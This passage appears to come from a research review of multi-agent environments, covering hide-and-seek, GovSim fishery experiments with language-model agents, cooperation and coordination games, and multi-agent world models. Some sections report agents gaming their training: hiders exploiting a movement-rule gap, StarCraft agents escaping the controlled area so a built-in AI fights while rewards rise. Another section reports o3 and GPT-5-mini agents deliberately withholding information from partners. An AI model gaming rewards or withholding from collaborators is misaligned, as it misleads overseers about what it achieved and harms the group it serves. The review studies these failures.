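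Agents can also exploit gaps in a game's rules that don't involve physics. In Baker and colleagues' food protection game, three hiders had to keep two seekers away from 50 food pellets. The researchers hoped the hiders would build large forts around the food. During the preparation phase, however, the program stopped the seekers from moving themselves but let others move them, so the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The game already penalized hiders for going too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When the researchers extended this penalty to the whole game, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner, though this took about twice as much training.

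A rising reward can hide the problem. Dharna and colleagues report a case from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a team of trained agents fights a computer opponent. Rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area in which the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, which is quite good, then took over the fighting. The researchers changed how the program handled the boundary so that this no longer worked. Such a repair is possible because the fault is in a particular piece of code, which is not the case when a language model narrates the world and gets an update wrong.

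### Transfer tests

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents could use what they had learned in five single-agent tasks with the same physics and the same kinds of objects. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained on count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
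|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | slightly better than both others |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | slightly better than both others |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | slightly better than both others |
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and recall how many went each way | slightly worse than count-based exploration |
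| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final reward as starting from scratch, but slower |

The last result is the most disappointing, because these agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills are entangled in a way that further training cannot easily separate, and that the three successes came from reusing its representations of the scene. OpenAI acknowledged in its post on the experiment that a little extra training is not enough for the agents to apply their building skill in other contexts.

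In a further test, the researchers trained a copy of the policy from each of the six stages on the same tasks. On Lock and Return, the copy from the last stage did 20% better than the one from the first. On the two building tasks, the copy from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the rest. Each comparison rests on only three runs, or six for the blueprint task, so small differences mean little. But this test, too, gives little evidence that the agents learned tool use as a general skill. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist, asked in an interview with Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them an animal's ability to solve new problems on the spot. These results suggest that the training fitted the agents to one niche.

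### Later versions

Few groups have the resources to repeat this 2019 result. The closest replication is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for spreading reinforcement learning over many machines. They used the original environment settings, network and training parameters, and reached ramp defence up to five times faster than the 2019 paper reports. With the same resources, this took almost twice as long in an arena of double the size. They describe only the first four strategies, so the replication does not cover box surfing. It is also not fully independent, since its senior author, Yi Wu, co-wrote the original paper.

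Two smaller studies modified the game. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) finds four stages in a simple arena with one room, one box and one ramp. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) claims that strategies appeared much faster with batches about one-twentieth the size of OpenAI's. However, the speeds are hard to compare because its seekers also earn a small reward for each frame in which they see a hider, and a game ends when a seeker touches a hider.

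*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to the game with an agent built on a pretrained model. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Both act by writing short Python programs, and their networks do not change between games. After each round of five games, each role reviews what happened and adds notes to a "playbook" for its next round. Hiders built a shelter by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (about 50 games). The paper's abstract presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency over the millions of games in 2019, but the body rightly cautions that the game counts can't be compared as a direct ratio. The 2019 agents started from random networks, while a pretrained model already has general knowledge of ramps and walls, and its training data may even have included descriptions of the original experiment. The result also comes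 from a single recorded run.

*AgentGarten* combines a coded environment with a learned one. Code computes the state and the effects of every action, and a neural network turns the bare geometry into realistic video, which is all the agents see. Errors in the video can therefore mislead an agent but can't change the state. The same method of rounds and playbooks also worked in a cooperative task, in which two agents drive cars from opposite ends of a bridge wide enough for only one. The time until both had crossed fell from 71 seconds in the first round to 41 in the fourth, with one game per round.

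## GovSim and later studies: language-model agents under coded rules

Researchers can tell a language model the rules of its world, whereas a network in Melting Pot or hide-and-seek has to learn by trial and error what its world rewards. GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) gives language-model agents the rules of a problem much like Commons Harvest. Five agents share a lake. Every month they decide how much to fish and then discuss the result in plain English, while ordinary code keeps track of the fish stock. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used GovSim to test whether such agents can preserve a shared resource when nobody is in charge.

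### The fishery

The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the start of a month, each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program removes all five catches at once. If the agents want more than the lake contains, the program hands out the fish ton by ton to randomly chosen agents until none are left. Whatever stays in the lake then doubles, up to the cap. With $h_t$ for the stock at the start of month $t$ and $H_t$ for the total catch,

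$$h_{t+1} = \min\big(100,\; 2\,(h_t - H_t)\big)$$

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery has collapsed. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months. The agents' instructions do not mention the 12-month limit and only ask them to maximise their income over many months.

At 10 tons each, the agents take 50 tons, the other 50 double to 100, and the lake lasts. Each agent lands 120 tons over the run. At 12 tons each, the lake is empty within three months:

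| Month | Stock at the start | Catch wanted | Left in the lake | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The agents now average 32 tons instead of 120. One agent can still gain by taking more. Suppose one takes 20 tons while the others take 10. The stock drops to 80, and the group has to cut its next catch from 50 tons to 30 to bring the stock back to 100. If the agents share that cut equally, each gives up 4 tons. The agent that took more is then 6 tons ahead, each of the others is 4 tons behind, and the group has lost 10 tons.

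A program that doesn't use language can solve this problem. *Kant-Q* (2026) presents a learning algorithm that picks one action for all agents. In a version of the fishery with eight possible catch sizes, the algorithm catches the full 120 tons for every agent. Because the rules are explicit, the paper can also compute the best plan exactly, using value iteration, and compare learned play with it.

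### Survival rates in 2024

Piatti and colleagues used the same arithmetic in three scenarios: the fishery, a pasture where shepherds graze their flocks, and a river that factory owners pollute by making widgets. They ran each of more than a dozen models five times per scenario, with the same model controlling all five agents. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months.

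| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7% |

All the other models scored zero. Most of them caught an average of exactly 20 tons per agent in the fishery, which means they emptied the lake in the first month. Survival didn't guarantee a good catch, since GPT-4o's agents kept the fishery going in every run but fished so cautiously that they caught only 71 tons each, against 109 for GPT-4 Turbo's.

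These models are long out of date, so the differences between the columns are now more interesting than the rates themselves, especially since the stock follows the same equation in all three. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to track only one quantity, whereas the pasture has both sheep and grass. But Claude 3 Opus did better in the pasture than in the fishery, so this can't be the whole explanation.

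### Conversation and universalization

Piatti and colleagues measured the value of conversation by removing it for the four models with a survival rate above 10%. Overuse of the resource rose by 22% (the paper's introduction gives 21%). The test did not cover the weaker models. Agents talk only after the first harvest, and by then those models had usually emptied the lake, so conversation came too late to help them.

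The other intervention, universalization, comes from moral philosophy and means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. The researchers added a line to each agent's memory stating that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount, which the program calculates from the current stock. On average, the line extended survival by four months and raised each agent's gain by 29 units.

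The added line prompts moral reasoning, but it also gives the agents the sustainable amount, which may have helped more. In separate tests, models that could work out this amount themselves also survived longer in GovSim, and no model chose a sustainable catch on its own more than 30% of the time. But having the number was not always enough. With the added line, Llama-3-70B went from no successes to five out of five in both the fishery and the river, yet still failed every time in the pasture.

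Cooperation also failed more often when a selfish agent joined the group. In one experiment, four GPT-4o agents interacted for three simulated months before a newcomer arrived that was told to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The survival rate across the three scenarios fell from 53% to 33%.

### Replications and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model. Each retested model passed or failed as it had in 2024. The study also added DeepSeek-V3, which caught 119 of the possible 120 tons.

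Some runs also combined different models in one group. GPT-4o-mini on its own emptied the lake in the first month. When a single GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished once, heard their objections and cut its catch, and the lake survived in all three runs. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one of three runs, and with three or four it never did. The program had no rule against overfishing, so the restraint came entirely from the other agents.

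*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes closest to testing current models. It uses a GovSim variant with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each agent needs seven tons of fish a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. The lake can support all five agents, which together need 35 tons a month and can safely take 50. In 72.5% of the 40 runs, the lake lasted 12 months with at least one agent still fishing, and in 52.5% no agent starved.

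In a second condition, agents could write laws as short Python programs and vote on them, and were bound by the outcome. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75%, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. These figures are hard to compare with those of 2024 because of the added need for food, and stronger models than these eight were available by the time the study came out. Still, the figures show that models after GPT-4 continued to overfish.

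Such variants are easy to build in a coded world, because researchers can change one rule and keep the rest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), for example, gives one agent the right to take everything that remains in the pool.

### When helping costs nothing

An agent in GovSim may overfish because it is greedy or because it can't calculate a sustainable catch. To separate willingness from skill, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game without conflicts of interest. Ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. An agent can ask for pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks, all at no cost. It earns nothing by sending, but the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

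The obvious best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others request, and submit immediately. Since an agent asks in one round and submits in the next, ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that follows this policy finished 204, which the researchers used as the ceiling.

The researchers then had a program handle one side of the exchange at a time. If the program sends all the requests, a shortfall should come from agents that don't answer. If it answers them all, a shortfall should come from agents that ask for the wrong things or fail to submit. All figures are percentages of the ceiling.

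| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to cooperate but did so poorly. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini agents withheld information, and the agents' private notes often contain explicit reasons for doing so. The effects of two remedies are consistent with this diagnosis. Spelling out the best policy roughly doubled the output of the models that cooperated poorly, and a small bonus for each honest answer helped the models that withheld information.

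o3-mini doesn't fit so well. In normal play, it gave honest answers to 95% of the requests it received, and its groups reached half the ceiling. When the requests were automated, which should have made the task easier, output fell to 17%. This may be because the program asks every listed holder for every missing piece, and the agent copes badly with so many requests. If so, part of its apparent unwillingness is another failure of skill. The paper's title also suggests more than the data show. Across the eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a relationship in either direction.

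The method depends on fixed rules. Helping has no downside for an agent here because the program attaches no penalty to it. If a language model narrated the same office, it might write that answering a colleague took up the afternoon, and an agent that kept quiet would then have had a reason to.

### Cooperation or habit

GovSim rewards restraint in almost every situation, so an agent that always takes a fair share looks the same as one that has understood the stakes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a game in which the two come apart. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability $p$. A player who has paid $x_i$ in total can therefore expect

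$$u_i = \begin{cases} 40 - x_i & \text{if the pool reaches 120} \\ (1-p)(40 - x_i) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Each player who contributes the fair share of 20 has 20 left. If nobody contributes, each can expect $40(1-p)$, where $p$ is the risk. The two options are equal at $p = ½$. At a risk of 0.9, players who contribute nothing can expect only 4, so the group should meet the target. At a risk of 0.1, they can expect 36, which is 16 more than each would have left if all six contributed their fair share. At zero risk, contributing can only lower a player's own payoff, whatever the others do.

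The study ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In single-model groups, four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every risk level above zero, and four contributed even at zero risk. Human groups in earlier versions of the game mostly reached the target only when the risk was high.

One objection to the standard prompt is that it doesn't give the agents a goal. It calls the pool a "climate account", states that the group must reach the target and contains two hints at an equal split. Replacing the loaded words with neutral ones changed little. Telling each agent that only its own final payout mattered reduced payments at zero risk for most models, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying the fair share at high risk. Several models correctly identified the better strategy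 at each level of risk in separate questions and then paid the same amount as before, so ignorance doesn't explain their payments.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model among five scripted partners. With three choices in each of ten rounds, there are 59,049 possible sequences of moves, so a computer can check them all and find the one that earns the most. The target is out of reach if the partners never pay, and they reach it without help if they always pay 4. The best response in both cases is to pay nothing, but no model did so, and two kept paying after the outcome was settled. The calculation is exact, and can show for certain that a payment was wasted, only because the partners and the payoff rule are both code.

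Whether contributing a fair share puts a model at a disadvantage depends on which agents it plays with. Within one group, agents that contribute less always earn more, so if agents copy the highest earner in their own group, the model that contributes least takes over and the group succeeds less often. In larger populations with random mixing, the model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk.

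### Coordination without conversation

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with people in a guessing game like the one in Riedl's test for emergent coordination. Each player names a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players don't see one another's guesses or the total. After each round, they learn either only whether the total was too high or too low, or also by exactly how much. A game lasts at most 15 rounds. The human data come from an experiment that Roberts and Goldstone published in 2011, and the new study used the same targets and group sizes, from 2 to 17 players.

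Human groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds on average when they learned the exact error, while language-model groups of that size needed between 5.0 and 13.8. When groups learned only the direction of the error, humans needed 9.3 rounds and every kind of language-model group was faster. The models failed to use the more precise information, and they hardly improved over a session of ten games, whereas people did.

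The logs show part of the reason. If a group of three is 30 too low and each player adds 30, the total ends up 60 too high, so each player has to guess how much of the correction to leave to the others. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error and language-model groups about 139%. Starting from 30 too high, that would leave the humans 7 too high and the models about 12 too low. An overshoot of that size still shrinks from round to round, so it can't be the only problem. The models also changed their guesses far more often. In large groups, 19% of human players kept one number for an entire game with exact feedback, while no language-model agent ever did. The players who kept one number gave the others a steadier total to work with.

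The models in this comparison, such as DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to make a small Qwen model change its guesses less often, so changing guesses frequently is not a fixed property of language models.

Exact rules make it possible to calculate a benchmark, but it may not be the right one. In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource. With three agents and one unit, agents that each request with probability ⅓ overload the system 25.9% of the time. Across all their settings, Mori and Johnson found overload rates of 53.8% for smaller models and 72.5% for larger ones, and concluded that language models often do worse than chance. But the agents were told to maximise their own payoff,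 and an agent is rewarded for staying away only if the others overload the system. Under that rule, when three self-interested agents each request with probability ½, none can gain by changing its strategy, and they overload the system half the time, which is close to the smaller models' rate. The comparison by size is also weak, because other conditions varied along with the models.

### The wording of fixed rules

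Renaming the apples in Melting Pot would not change the behaviour of an agent that learns from scratch, but it might change a language model's, because the name is part of the model's input and the model has learned associations with the word from its training text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) includes such wording in its formal model. Alongside the states, actions and transition function, it defines functions that describe the game, the players' roles and past events in words, so two environments can have identical rules but different descriptions.

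They tested the effect with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 points together, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. She can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for half a point. The two have never met, so they haven't agreed on what the light means. If Bob guesses and has a chance $q$ of reading the signal correctly, signalling is worth $20q - 10$ points on average. That beats the certain 5 points from removing the wall only if $q$ is above ¾.

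Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that the light's meaning was arbitrary but treated "on" as naturally meaning cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated it as naturally meaning dog. Several models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so it gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

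The researchers then changed only the wording and asked each model for its move 100 times from the same position. When the light was red or blue instead of on or off, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the whole description into German made Qwen3-14B even more likely to give up and take the single point. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5-mini played badly in every version. Labels can legitimately help, since strangers often coordinate on whatever stands out, but here the same change of label had opposite effects on different models. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

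GovSim shows the same sensitivity. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where agents must clear away trash before it becomes unlivable, a task they describe as mathematically equivalent. Nearly all the models succeeded, including Llama-2-13B and GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in the first month. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as flatmates do, but they never did this as fishers. A simpler explanation may also be that some agents tend to name large numbers, which leads them to overfish the lake but clear plenty of trash from the house. Translating the fishery scenario into Japanese made less difference. DeepSeek-V3 still kept fish in the lake for 12 months, though its average catch fell from 119 tons to 86.

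Other wording changes alter the goal the agent is given, and the reworded version should count as a different task. In Rehm's study, one added sentence could raise agents' support from 2.5% to 91% for a law that removed them from the group. Some of the added sentences appealed to a duty to the community and others to self-interest, so some change in the votes is unsurprising, but the size of the change is surprising.

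A survival rate from a single prompt therefore depends on both the model and the story in the prompt. With coded rules, researchers can change the story while keeping the equation for the fish stock the same, but in a narrated world the new wording could also change what the narrator decides. Researchers can also use wording to help agents coordinate. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short text of general principles for coordinating with strangers, the agents in Cat & Dog consistently removed the wall and took their 5 points.

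## CoDreamer: predictive models learned inside Melting Pot

GovSim's agents can read the rules of their world, whereas each of the original Melting Pot agents trained for a billion steps. Agents can reduce the play they need by learning a model of the world from the play recorded so far and then practising inside it. Edan Toledo and Amanda Prorok tried this in *CoDreamer*, using four Melting Pot games and 500,000 steps per run.

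### Practising on imagined play

CoDreamer extends DreamerV3, a method for single agents. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agents play the real game with their current policies, and the program stores what they saw, did and earned.
2. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code of 32 symbols with 32 possible values each. That makes 160 bits, in place of an image of about 98,000.
3. A network learns to predict the next code from the agent's history and its action. Other parts learn to predict the reward and whether the episode ends.
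4. Starting from a stored moment, the model rolls forward for 15 steps, treating each prediction as if it were an observation. The policy chooses the actions, and training makes an action more likely if it led to more predicted reward than expected.
5. The agents go back to the real game with the improved policy and collect new data.

The core of the model is

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(\cdot \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim g(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

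where $h_t$ is a running memory, $o_t$ the observation and $a_t$ the agent's action. In real play, $q$ computes the code $z_t$ from the observation. In imagination there is no observation, so $g$ guesses the code from memory alone. Training pulls the guess $\hat{z}_t$ towards the real code, and it also requires the code to contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

Each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate and imagined sequences have to be short. In Commons Harvest, where an apple takes at least 40 steps on average to grow back, most sequences of 15 steps would end before the agent benefited from restraint. A second network, the critic, has to estimate the reward that comes after the sequence ends.

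A policy may also learn to exploit mistakes in the model, much as the seekers in hide-and-seek exploited the rule for moving. But these mistakes are in a learned copy of the game, and the reported scores come from the coded original. An inaccurate model can therefore produce a bad agent but can't inflate its reported score.

### How partners' habits turn into laws of nature

Suppose agent $i$ learns a model from its own records, which contain the state $s$, its action $a_i$ and the next state $s'$. The next state also depends on the other agents' actions, $a_{-i}$, which the records leave out. By the law of total probability, the model learns

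$$p(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i} \mid s, a_i)\; p(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

If all agents choose at the same time and base their choices only on $s$, the partners' actions don't depend on $a_i$. The first factor is then simply their policy:

$$p(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The first factor is whatever the partners did during the recordings, and the second is the true rule of the world. The model learns only the sum, so it can't separate the two. This does no harm while the partners stay the same, as they do in Melting Pot's tests. Once the partners change their policy, the model is wrong even though the world's rules are the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this combination of world and partners, as one agent experiences it, a "perspective environment".

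GovSim's fishery shows the size of the error. Suppose the lake is full and agent A tries various catches while its four partners take 10 tons each. A's model learns to predict a next stock of $\min(100,\, 2(60 - a))$, where $a$ is A's catch. Then the partners switch to 12 tons each.

| A's catch | Stock the model predicts | True stock with partners at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 84 |
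| 20 | 80 | 64 |

To keep the lake full, A would now have to cut its catch from 10 tons to 2. If everyone carries on as before, the stock falls from 100 to 84 and then to 52, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. It would look to A as if the fish had started breeding more slowly.

A model that receives all five catches doesn't have this problem, because the fish regrow by the same rule whoever the partners are. To look ahead, A must also forecast what the partners will do, but it can correct that forecast without relearning how the fish regrow.

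The derivation also assumed that the partners' choices are independent of A's once the state is known. That assumption fails if the model's state leaves out something they all react to. If the five agents agree in conversation to fish less, and the model doesn't include the conversation, A's small catches will coincide with healthy stocks in the records. The model then attributes the effect of the others' restraint to A.

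Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, describe the same confusion in negotiations. People may concede when they already expect a deal, so a model can learn that concessions precede deals without learning whether a concession would help in another situation. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the action at random and checking the forecast against the response. Of the 106 works whose main evaluation Jiang and Wang could classify, only two compared a forecast with a real person's response to an assigned action. Both assigned it at random, but neither involved a language model.

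The evidence of how much unpredictable partners matter in practice is less direct. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) reports that a learned model's error levelled off at about 0.20 in two games, Tag and Spread, but fell lower in two simulated-robot tasks. It attributes the remaining error to the other agents' intentions. However, it also mentions the games' coarser time steps and limited set of actions, and the robots moved more smoothly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of partners.

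### Messages between the models

Toledo and Prorok first built a version without communication, IDreamer, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. The agents share one network, but each predicts using only its own observations and actions, so IDreamer has the problem derived above.

CoDreamer links agents in a graph, connecting any two that are close enough to communicate. A graph neural network passes messages between connected agents at two levels, letting each agent combine its own data with its neighbours'. Messages between the world models help predict codes, rewards and the end of the episode. The networks that choose actions and estimate future reward exchange separate messages, which are learned to increase reward.

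During imagination, CoDreamer simulates linked agents together, so a neighbour's imagined behaviour comes from its current policy. IDreamer instead infers that behaviour from old recordings. The links stay fixed from the start of the sequence, on the assumption that nearby agents matter most over 15 steps.

An agent with no links falls back to IDreamer. A stranger who sends no messages, or messages the network can't interpret, would therefore bring back the original problem.

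Toledo and Prorok built the Sequential Estimate Game to check that messages improve the predictions. Each of four agents holds a number and has to guess a target that depends partly on its neighbours' numbers. CoDreamer's prediction errors were much lower than IDreamer's. In this game, however, an agent's next number depends on its neighbours' current numbers and not on what they do in the same step. The test therefore shows that messages can supply hidden information, but provides less evidence about whether they help when partners change their habits.

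### Four games with one shared reward

The Melting Pot tests used these games:

- **Daycare:** A parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, but a child can pick only from shrubs and eats only one kind. A child that goes 200 steps without fruit throws a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent can't earn anything.
- **Cooperative Mining:** One agent alone can mine iron, which is worth 1. Gold is worth 8 to each of two miners, but both have to work on it within three steps of each other.
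- **Collaborative Cooking, Asymmetric:** Two cooks in separate kitchens make tomato soup. Each can manage alone, but they do much better if they divide the work.
- **Collaborative Cooking, Forced:** One cook has the tomatoes and plates, while the other has the pots and the serving point, so neither can earn anything alone.

The comparison included IPPO, in which each agent learns independently without a world model. Scores run from 0 for the worst result observed in a game to 1 for the best. The table gives the average of the middle half of the runs, with four runs per game and 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The three tasks from VMAS, a physics simulator, require coordinated movement.

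| | CoDreamer | IDreamer | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Melting Pot games | 0.48 (0.45–0.50) | 0.30 (0.17–0.44) | 0.05 (0.05–0.06) |
| Three VMAS tasks | 0.84 (0.82–0.84) | 0.81 (0.79–0.82) | 0.79 (0.78–0.79) |
| Sequential Estimate Game | 0.97 (0.96–0.97) | 0.90 (0.84–0.91) | 0.79 (0.78–0.83) |

CoDreamer's lead over IPPO in Melting Pot mostly shows that a world model speeds up learning, since 500,000 steps are very few for learning from pixels without one. Its lead over IDreamer is better evidence that communication helps. A version in which only the world models exchange messages did almost as well as the full system in Melting Pot, so most of the benefit seems to come from better predictions. In VMAS, however, the same version did worse than IDreamer.

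Agents can score 1 without mastering a game. The best return in the Forced kitchen was 49, compared with 2,514 in the Asymmetric one, so even the best agents probably cooked very little when they had to rely on each other.

The bigger limitation for studying cooperation is that Toledo and Prorok replaced each player's own reward with the sum of everyone's. The agents still have to work out how to help each other, but helping no longer conflicts with their own interests. In Daycare, the parent gains as much when the child eats a fruit as when the parent eats it, and no miner has a reason to prefer its own iron to the group's gold.

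The researchers were interested in cooperative performance, not social generalisation, so they also left the unfamiliar partners out of their tests. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about trust, forgiveness or deception, which Leibo and colleagues thought agents would need to understand in Melting Pot.

### Stronger systems since 2024

CoDreamer is now mainly of historical interest. In *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025) reduced real play to 50,000 steps. Agents in their system, MATWM, don't exchange messages. Each agent predicts its teammates' next actions from its own observations and practises alone with these imagined teammates. The world model trains mostly on recent recordings to keep up with changes in the teammates' behaviour.

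MATWM did better than four methods without world models in all seven Melting Pot games tested. In a mushroom-gathering game its median score was 146.8, against 9.2 for the best of the four, and in Stag Hunt it was 7.2 against 1.2. Deihim and colleagues did not compare MATWM with CoDreamer. They describe MATWM as the first multi-agent world model to learn from images, although CoDreamer had already learned from them.

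The tests included two social dilemmas, Stag Hunt and Chicken, but the scores are averages over all the agents, so they don't show whether some agents exploited others. Again, the agents weren't tested with unfamiliar partners.

The effect of removing MATWM's teammate predictor varied by game. The win rate in a StarCraft battle with eight agents fell from 65% to zero, while the score in the mushroom game fell only to 130.0 and the score in a cooperative version of Pong rose slightly. Performance also dipped at times during training. Deihim and colleagues suspect that the world model was falling behind the agents' policies, which would be a milder form of the fishery error.

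Other systems learn the rule for all agents' actions together, but the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) deal with this by giving the model one agent's action at a time.

In the fishery, if each of the five agents takes between 10 and 12 tons from a full lake, the next stock will be between 80 and 100 tons. Adding one agent's catch to the model's input narrows this range by 4 tons, so only one value is left once all five are included. The system narrows its predictions in this way with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. Zhang and colleagues report more accurate predictions and better control than earlier world models in simulated-robot tasks, including some with two robotic hands.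 *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) also handles the agents in sequence, but gives each robot its own model.

The most recent comparison, *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), uses the StarCraft battles, where an enemy's survival depends on what the whole team attacks. During training, a joint predictor takes in every agent's state and action and predicts the code of each agent's next observation. Each agent then updates its own state from that code exactly as it would in a real battle, so it doesn't learn to rely on information it won't have later. After training, the agents no longer need the joint predictor and exchange no messages.

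The table compares the average win rates of MA-JEPA, DMAWM (another world-model system from 2026) and MAPPO (which has no world model) after equal amounts of play.

| Battle | Steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colossi against 64 zerglings | 200,000 | 78.3% | 75.3% | 0% |
| Corridor | 400,000 | 66.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Three stalkers against four zealots | 100,000 | 74.0% | 95.7% | 0% |
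| Average of all eight battles tested | 100,000–400,000 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 33.9% |

Kaplowitz and colleagues emphasise that MA-JEPA matched or beat the best competing world model in four of the eight battles, but DMAWM did slightly better on average. With at most three training runs per battle, the two are about equal. Both did much better than the 2025 systems. MATWM, for example, won only 7% of its battles against 64 zerglings after the same amount of play, though in a different version of StarCraft.

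MA-JEPA did worse against the zealots, which the agents have to approach, hit and retreat from repeatedly. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that the imagined sequences are too short to cover this pattern. The same limitation would make it hard to learn restraint in Commons Harvest.

All the agents in these StarCraft battles share a goal. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026), one of the newest papers in this line, still assumes a shared reward, and Deihim and colleagues leave mixed motives to future work. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that training with joint information also assumes fixed or known partners. That assumption is reasonable for a team of robots from one laboratory, but in a fishery with competing owners, no agent could count on training against the others'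 policies, and each might have reason to send misleading messages.

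## Solaris and later systems: shared worlds generated as video

CoDreamer uses its predictions only to train its agents. A video world model turns its predictions into pictures, so a person or a program can play in it much as in an ordinary game. *Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model for two players of Minecraft, a game about digging up and placing cubic blocks.

### Frames in place of a state

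At each step, the model takes the recent frames and the players' actions and generates the next frame for each player. Those frames then become part of the input for the following step. No game program runs in the background. With $x_i^t$ for what player $i$ sees at time $t$ and $a_i^t$ for what the player does, the model learns

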